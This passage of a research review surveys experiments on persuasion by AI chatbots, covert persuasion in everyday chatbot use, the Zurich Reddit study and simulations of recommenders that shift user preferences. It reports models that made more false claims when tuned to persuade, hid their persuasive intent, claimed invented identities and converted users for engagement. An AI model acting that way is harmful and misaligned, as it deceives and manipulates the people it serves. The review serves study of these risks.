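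None of the other records described here measured a loss of sympathy either. The survey on DC Weekly measured whether readers agreed with claims about the war, which they could do without caring less about Ukrainians. The closest measure is a pair of questions in the 2016 study about the border wall and the Muslim travel ban, and exposure to the Russian posts had no detectable relationship with the answers. But those questions are about policy, and someone could oppose the ban on legal grounds or support it out of fear, regardless of how much they cared about Muslims.

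The 2016 study had most of what such a test needs, because it surveyed the same people before and after and recorded what had appeared in their timelines. With a few more questions in both surveys about how much people cared when a Muslim or a migrant came to harm, the study could have checked whether that concern changed.

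## Controlled experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Most exposed AI-assisted influence operations reached few people, so they are poor evidence of how AI could affect an attentive audience. Researchers have tested this by paying tens of thousands of people to talk to chatbots. Participants' opinions often moved by about ten points on a 100-point scale after less than 15 minutes. It is less clear what changed in these people or how much of the change lasted.

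### The standard experiment

Participants first rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them either to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side or to a comparison group. People in the comparison group hear no argument on the issue, though in some experiments they chat with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. The conversation usually lasts two to ten exchanges, and then everyone rates the statement again.

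The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where people started. Suppose both groups start at 50, and the group that hears the chatbot's arguments finishes at 62 while the comparison group finishes at 52. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because the comparison group moved two points without hearing any argument, perhaps because the first question made them think.

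These are points on a scale, not percentages of people. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a quarter of the people moved 40 points and the rest did not move. Some experiments instead report the percentage-point change in the share of people who support a policy.

Participants who spend ten minutes with a chatbot that favours a policy can easily guess what the researchers are studying. Some may report more agreement than they feel, out of politeness. Giving the comparison group a neutral chat doesn't remove this problem.

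### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design to compare 19 language models on 707 political issues. Its three experiments involved 42,357 British people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they typically stayed for seven.

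A 200-word message from one of OpenAI's models moved opinion by six or seven points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about three points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their experiments were much smaller.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in their first stage of training. Post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

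The team also trained models specifically to persuade. Having models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made almost no difference. The team then trained a separate "reward model" on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts varied less.

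The largest gain from post-training was 51%, apparently for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect rose from about six points to nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards of large companies. The warning is reasonable, but this particular system still depended on a large company's product, because the reward model that chose the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o.

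The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the listener added 0.4 points, consistent with the modest gains from targeting in earlier experiments.

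Most of these differences seem to depend on how many factual claims the chatbot makes. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that this "information density" explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that their conditions produced. The evidence is indirect because they randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, and telling a chatbot to use facts may also change its tone or the length of its replies.

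### More claims, less accuracy

A second AI model with web search checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. When the chatbots were instructed to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and, in one experiment, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. Selecting replies with the reward model also reduced accuracy slightly. Imitating successful conversations improved accuracy by about five points but didn't make the models more persuasive.

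Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is about seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

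The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works. In a more informative analysis of the other conversations, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than conditions with the same total number of claims but fewer false ones.

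### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People may change their opinion of a policy more easily than their choice of president. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Ratings moved two or three points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

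The effects were larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where they reached double digits. They were also larger in Canada and Poland, averaging about ten points, according to Brewminate, which cites a news report in *Nature*. The Massachusetts result fits the evidence from canvassing that voters are easier to persuade on questions without party labels. Canadian and Polish candidates do have party labels, but voters there may have held less fixed views of them than Americans held of Trump and Harris.

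The AI shifted participants' views even though, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, they knew it would try to persuade them. Distrust may protect people better than a warning does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that, in experiments where ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions, it was less convincing to people who thought it was politically biased.

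Supplying facts was also one of the best predictors of success among the 27 strategies in Lin and colleagues' experiments. In every country, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest the models may have learned unevenly about the two sides.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with advertisements within one survey, whereas the claim that chatbots are four times as effective comes from comparing different people in different studies. Its two experiments had 19,145 American participants and covered two policies, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally. In the first experiment, some people watched a campaign advertisement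 of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of the tuition policy, and others talked to a chatbot that argued for it. The advertisement raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

The chatbots had a larger effect, but an advertisement of a minute or less achieved two-thirds of it. The typical chatbot wrote over 600 words, which take a couple of minutes to read, so the advertisement may have been more persuasive per minute. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead adjusted a result from an earlier study to their sample, which gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

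They also tested the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which was to use facts. The table shows how many percentage points each company's model added to the share of people who sided with the chatbot.

| Model family | Plain instruction, August 2025 | Facts, August 2025 | Plain instruction, November 2025 | Facts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
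| Gemini (Google) | 16.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 17.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 14.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction clearly made OpenAI's models less persuasive in both experiments. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but their gains in August were under one point and could easily be due to chance. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 often suggested something concrete to do, such as calling a state representative, and conversations with more of these suggestions had larger shifts. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger shifts. But the suggestions may not have caused the shifts, because a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who already seem to be agreeing.

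These results show that telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. They are weaker evidence that the number of claims doesn't matter, because Chen and colleagues did not count claims. A newer model might already use plenty of facts without being told to, and asking for more might leave less room for whatever else it does well.

### AI against human experts

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders and found almost no difference in persuasiveness (0.02 SD). The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. The result is reasonable for those older models, but it is a poor guide to how persuasive current ones are.

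Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much more skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they arranged almost 19,000 typed conversations in which participants talked to either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on British policy issues, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

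| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The first two experiments included everyone in the table except the canvassers, and no individual in them had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

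The AI's average effect of about 13 points was only slightly above the best model's 11.8 points in the 2025 experiments. The issues, comparison groups and mix of models differed, but models seem to have improved much more slowly at persuasion than at mathematics or programming.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back and giving them a tool for practising against the AI. The tool also showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points in the experiment before coaching and 4.1 points in the one after it.

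When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI's typical reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater's had 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limited AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

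This suggests that the AI won by saying more, not by arguing better. If so, its lead may be smaller in speech, where it couldn't deliver 300 words in a second. The experiments tested only typed conversation, which was probably unfamiliar to the canvassers. The software also stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers might do better than the debaters.

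Persuading people with a large number of claims fits poorly with persuasion in the narrow sense, since nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Participants also seemed unable to tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A conversation like this contains honest reasons, but its false claims can mislead the listener much as deliberate deception would. Researchers have also used chatbots to argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

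### From opinions to actions

Participants can change a rating without committing to anything, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, for causes ranging from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, told the models to hide their persuasive intent. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the campaign. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950.

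The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions more than most of the other strategies did, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures in either experiment.

The team concludes that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. That may be right, but they had few approaches to compare, and those in the second experiment produced similar numbers of signatures. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The more convincing evidence is that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Like hate radio in Rwanda, the chatbots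 may have been better at getting people who already agreed to act than at making converts.

AI also raised more in donations than professional canvassers did. In their last experiment on human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. This difference of 14.7 pence is large, but people might be more careful with their own savings than with a pound they had just received.

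### Whether preferences changed

Factual claims were important to the chatbots' persuasion, which suggests that the chatbots mainly changed people's beliefs, not their preferences. In the petition experiments, the approaches that changed opinions most tended to be those from which people said they had learned most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The extra signatures are no better evidence of new preferences than the changes in opinion if most of them came from existing supporters.

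The AI was instructed to explain what each donation achieves, so it may only have changed people's beliefs about the charity, without making them care more about children. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than the others. If the conversation had made people care more about children in need, the change had faded or was too small to measure.

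*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment that comes closer to testing what people want. In it, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose one to keep from a large catalogue. Software randomly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, which is close to chance. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance made no significant difference. When the chatbot was instructed to hide the promotion, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and few people noticed any bias.

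Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and people the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as those who used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade. Most people who had wanted to keep their book still did.

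The chatbots changed what people chose, and people stood by those choices when they had to give up money for them. This doesn't show that the chatbots replaced one preference with another. To show that, Salvi and colleagues would have needed to know what people wanted beforehand, and many readers probably had no particular book in mind and would have been equally happy with dozens of titles. Still, where preferences are weak or unformed, a chatbot that helps people decide may have considerable influence over what they come to want.

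Evidence on concern for others is thinner. One strategy in the petition experiments was for the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of suffering. People reported feeling these emotions, and the strategy raised signing by between 16 and 21 points, but so did several strategies that didn't appeal to empathy. None of the experiments tried to make people care less about a group. The closest was the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which chatbots argued against the tuition policy for immigrants and the higher minimum wage to people who supported them. Across the two policies, the chatbots turned an additional 8% to 12% of supporters away. People could have stopped supporting the immigrants' tuition because of its cost or because they had come to care less about the immigrants, and the survey didn't measure their reasons.

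### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after their first British experiment. About a third of the effect on American voters' ratings of Harris and Trump also remained after a month. The effect of the early television advertisements for a candidate for governor vanished within a week.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments on human experts. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the policy issues again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may not be typical of the original participants.

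The small effect that remained months later is some evidence that participants had not merely been polite, since few would still remember which answer the researchers had seemed to want. But it was a seventh of the effect measured right after the conversation, and most of these participants had talked to the AI about each issue only once. If someone asks a chatbot about politics every week and it keeps taking the same side, it could renew the effect before it fades, as a daily broadcast does.

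## Field tests of AI persuasion in ordinary life

Most participants in the laboratory experiments talked to an unfamiliar chatbot about a subject the researchers chose, but people who use the same chatbot every week could encounter its opinions repeatedly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during regular use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, recruited people to use it for everyday tasks, and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about one economic policy.

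### Eight weeks with a hidden opinion

The team emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The service could search the web, generate images and hold spoken conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning a trip, to get them used to it, and their trust in it rose slightly.

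In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, 632 of those 1,738 had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, as in a typical laboratory experiment.

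The chatbot's hidden instructions were to add a sentence or two for or against basic income when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. For example, someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might get the budget, followed by a remark that a basic income would cushion people in that position. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the subject fit.

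Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

Even so, after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's version of the service. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered basic income at least once. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

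The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. The percentage points refer to support for a payment of $1,500 a month, treated as a vote for or against.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the hypothetical vote (points) | 1 | 21 |
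| 95% interval (points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction only. Weekly surveys, which asked one of the three questions in the final measure, showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear build-up. The shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale is the same as the average effect of a single campaign advertisement on a candidate's rating in the 2016 trials.

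### Why hidden persuasion did so little

Part of the tenfold gap arises because the figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, which includes the 40% who never encountered basic income. If the instructions had no effect on them, the effect per exposed person was:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Under a stricter definition, Velez and colleagues count people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side in at least one conversation, rather than just mentioning the policy. The instructions raised the share of people with such a conversation by 51 percentage points, and dividing the instructions' average effect by that share gives 0.068 SD. On either definition, exposed people moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

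Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a user might have read the last hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to insert an argument within a day of that survey, the effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD, or about two-fifths of the open effect. These people may have differed from the rest, but the pattern is consistent with each remark's effect fading quickly.

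A 54-word remark in an answer about something else is also a much weaker message than a whole conversation about the subject. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that this mattered more than secrecy did. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some got a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and others got a balanced version. The biased version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to about 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, and the last figure could be due to chance.

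So hidden persuasion can work when people are already discussing the subject. It may be a bigger risk for questions people regularly ask a chatbot, such as what to buy or whether to take a medicine, than for policies they seldom mention.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure produced a larger effect. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their attitudes moved no further. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because even if every conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference that small.

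Some users noticed the bias. On five-point scales, users of the biased chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them than the comparison group did, and were 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, so this doesn't show whether ordinary customers would have left. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could persuade more by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but that users would then spot the effort more easily. Grok's remarks about South Africa are an extreme example of such an obvious effort.

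### Finding people who will talk

For a political campaign, the open conversation looks far more useful, provided that voters agree to have it. If 1% of voters accept a conversation worth 21 points, the electorate moves by:

0.01 × 21 = 0.21 points

The estimate of 0.21 points assumes that none of the effect fades. If only a third remains after a month, as in some of the laboratory experiments, the shift falls to 0.07 points. Even without fading, 0.21 may be too high, because the chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, while a campaign would have some of its conversations with people who already agreed with it.

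The few available figures on acceptance are close to 1%. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a news feature in *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections also tried AI persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can exchange text messages with thousands of voters in a day, using material the campaign has approved. One candidate who used them, a Democrat in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If everyone who replied had shifted by 21 points, the average shift among targeted voters would have been 0.36 points.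 If only those who had long conversations had shifted that much, the average would have been 0.04 to 0.07 points.

People in the political texting business disagree about whether AI will help, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Some expect a revolution, while others think political texts are annoying whoever writes them. Annoyance could easily matter more than persuasion. In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, a loss of 0.4 points of support among the 98% who didn't reply would cancel out even the most optimistic gain. Most experiments can't detect such a loss because they force people to see the message and don't consider whether people regard this kind of outreach as legitimate, two limitations that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026).

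The difficulty of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The chatbot estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which is presumably most of the total, since generating the messages is very cheap.

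### Political phone calls from an AI

Talking on the phone takes less effort than typing, so voice might hold people's attention better. In a study published in *PNAS* in late 2026, Ethan Busby and colleagues had an AI telephone about 4,300 American adults. The researchers recruited the participants through a survey company in May and June 2025 and first asked them about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor, according to *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026). The AI then discussed one of these subjects with each person.

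According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, the calls lasted two or three minutes and used GPT-4o with 14 synthetic voices. The AI asked for the person's view and then gave several arguments against it. Participants knew in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, although it didn't identify itself as one during the call. On average, their views moved towards the AI's side, more so on defence than on aid to the poor.

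The study mainly tested whether male voices are more persuasive, and overall they were not. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary, reports that female voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing.

The average shift is harder to interpret because, as Век describes it, the researchers compared people's answers before and after the call. Someone who gives an unusually extreme answer in the first survey will tend to give a milder one in the second, even without a call. Because the AI always argued against the person's stated view, this drift would look like persuasion. The study also doesn't show how often AI calls would work in a real campaign, since the participants had signed up for the research. A campaign would have to call strangers, many of whom would not answer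 or would hang up.

For the calls about aid to the poor, the researchers asked whether such spending does more harm than good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthens democracy. The topic is related to concern for others, but none of these questions measures how much people care about the poor. Velez and colleagues asked whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on, which is closer to a question about values. But they combined the answers with those to two questions about basic income, so their main result doesn't show whether anyone's values changed.

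### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich found a ready audience for AI-written arguments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team secretly posted more than 1,500 AI-written replies there, some with invented biographies.

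According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model compared them, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. For some replies, the system also guessed a person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers running the experiment told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

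The researchers did not tell the forum's moderators until the experiment was over. After the moderators informed users in April 2025, Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Users had believed they were arguing with other people and had no chance to refuse to take part. Velez and colleagues also concealed what their chatbot was doing, but their participants had agreed to join a study and knew they were using an AI and might encounter persuasive material.

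The experiment also produced little usable evidence of how persuasive the AI was. The draft paper is no longer public. According to published counts, each account earned between 6 and 12 deltas, but this means little without a comparison with human replies to the same posts. And people who ask to have their minds changed are probably easier to persuade than most.

Reddit let the moderators release the AI's comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. About 46% linked the person or argument they were answering to a group or role, such as teenagers or Americans. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. Nearly all the comments disagreed with the user on something, although most also conceded a point. They were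 more confrontational than human replies on the forum and appealed to authority more often.

Jaidka and Ahmed also found that most comments contained cues that can trigger errors in reasoning, and 44% used a cue such as a vivid case that makes an event seem common. This finding is harder to judge because people also use vivid cases in honest arguments. The analysis didn't test which tactics changed anyone's mind, and the released data don't show which model wrote each comment. But the analysis does show that the models readily claimed false identities when the setup rewarded persuasive replies, which matters for any covert use of AI on social media.

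### What the small effects mean for AI risk

Tadepalli concludes from the lack of visible results that laboratory persuasion does not carry over to the real world. One of Tadepalli's arguments is that if AI-generated advertisements had worked in the midterms, Republicans should have beaten their polls, because Republican-affiliated groups did about 90% of the spending on them. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and an advertisement with generated pictures is very different from a conversation.

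Tadepalli's argument about attention is more convincing. People in experiments have agreed to listen, and the AI can send them long, detailed paragraphs, whereas a canvasser has to stop someone from closing the door. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one.

Linch also thinks that current AI systems probably don't outperform professionals outside the laboratory, but is less certain, because researchers know much less about AI's ability to persuade than about its ability to do mathematics or hack. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasion. An AI that was good at these could find its own audience, but experiments that pay people to listen would not measure that ability.

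Others reply that some AI systems already have people's attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI would differ from a salesman because people will have good reasons to trust a system that is usually right. The question is whether they will notice when it is wrong. The essay is about future systems, but a version of its argument applies to current ones. Someone who uses an AI search tool has asked for its answer, and someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may trust it as a friend. 虎嗅网 adds that if one AI became the main gateway to search, shopping and political news, even a small effect per conversation could give its owner a great deal of power. It also notes that people have often exaggerated the effects of new media.

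Velez and colleagues' experiment partly tests this reply, since their chatbot had its users' attention and still barely changed their views. But the experiment covered one policy over eight weeks, and the chatbot had restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion. Participants had used the chatbot for about a month, a short time to build the kind of trust the essay describes. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

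A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many subjects instead of one. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when only about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involved elections or voting, but 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. At the higher rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss one of these subjects about every 12 days. Velez and colleagues respond that a broad slant would give outsiders more chances to detect it, and that opinions on prominent issues are harder to change.

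Because so many people use chatbots, a very small effect on each user could matter more than a large effect on the few who accept a political conversation. Suppose half of all voters use the same chatbot and hidden instructions shift their votes by one point, the experiment's best estimate. The electorate would move by half a point, more than twice as much as if 1% of voters accepted a conversation that shifted their votes by 21 points. This assumes that ordinary users would encounter the arguments as often as the paid participants did, which is doubtful.

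The one-point estimate is also very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no effect. An experiment like this would need about 37,000 people to finish it to have a good chance of detecting a true one-point effect. At Velez and colleagues' response rate, that would mean emailing more than 70 million voters. A company with a popular chatbot could run the same test on its own users without emailing anyone.

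## Theories of how AI could amplify influence over preferences

A company that only wants people to keep using its product could change what they want without intending to. This is one of several theories of how AI might gain more influence than experiments have measured. Others involve crowds of AI personas, control of a single popular assistant, and AI systems that persuade people to give them power. Simulations support parts of these theories, but there are few tests on real people.

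### Systems that gain by changing the user

Imagine ranking software that shows a user one post in each of five rounds and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The user clicks on post X half the time, so showing X in every round gives an average of:

5 × 0.5 = 2.5 clicks

At first, the user clicks on post Y only 40% of the time. But seeing Y once gives the user a taste for it, and the click rate then rises to 70%. Showing Y in every round gives:

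0.4 + (4 × 0.7) = 3.2 clicks

Software that maximizes the next click will show post X, while software that maximizes total clicks over all five rounds will show post Y and change the user. The second kind doesn't need to understand the user or aim to change anyone. If it tries both posts on enough people, it will find that Y gets more clicks in total.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using artificial users who gradually came to prefer whatever they expected to enjoy most in their feeds. Some preferences made users more predictable and therefore easier to please. A recommender that maximised long-run engagement scored higher on engagement than one that maximised immediate engagement (7.49 against 5.71), and it pushed users much further from their original preferences. Judged by those original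 preferences, its choices were worth almost nothing to users, scoring −0.08 compared with 1.99 for the short-run recommender.

The researchers then trained a long-run recommender that was also rewarded for satisfying users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations. It stayed much closer to what users had first wanted, but its engagement score fell by about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that relies on advertising might not accept it.

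The simulation was also designed to reward changing preferences. It therefore shows that such an incentive can lead a system to change them, but not that real feeds do so. In the trial of X's feed, turning on the ranking led people to follow new accounts. This could be an early stage of a change in preferences, but the trial couldn't show whether people had come to want different things.

A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), gives a more general argument. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The total is positive after three rounds, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. The paper proves a version of this for simple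 settings where a person can change once and never change back. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing the person, because any initial drop in score matters less as the number of rounds grows.

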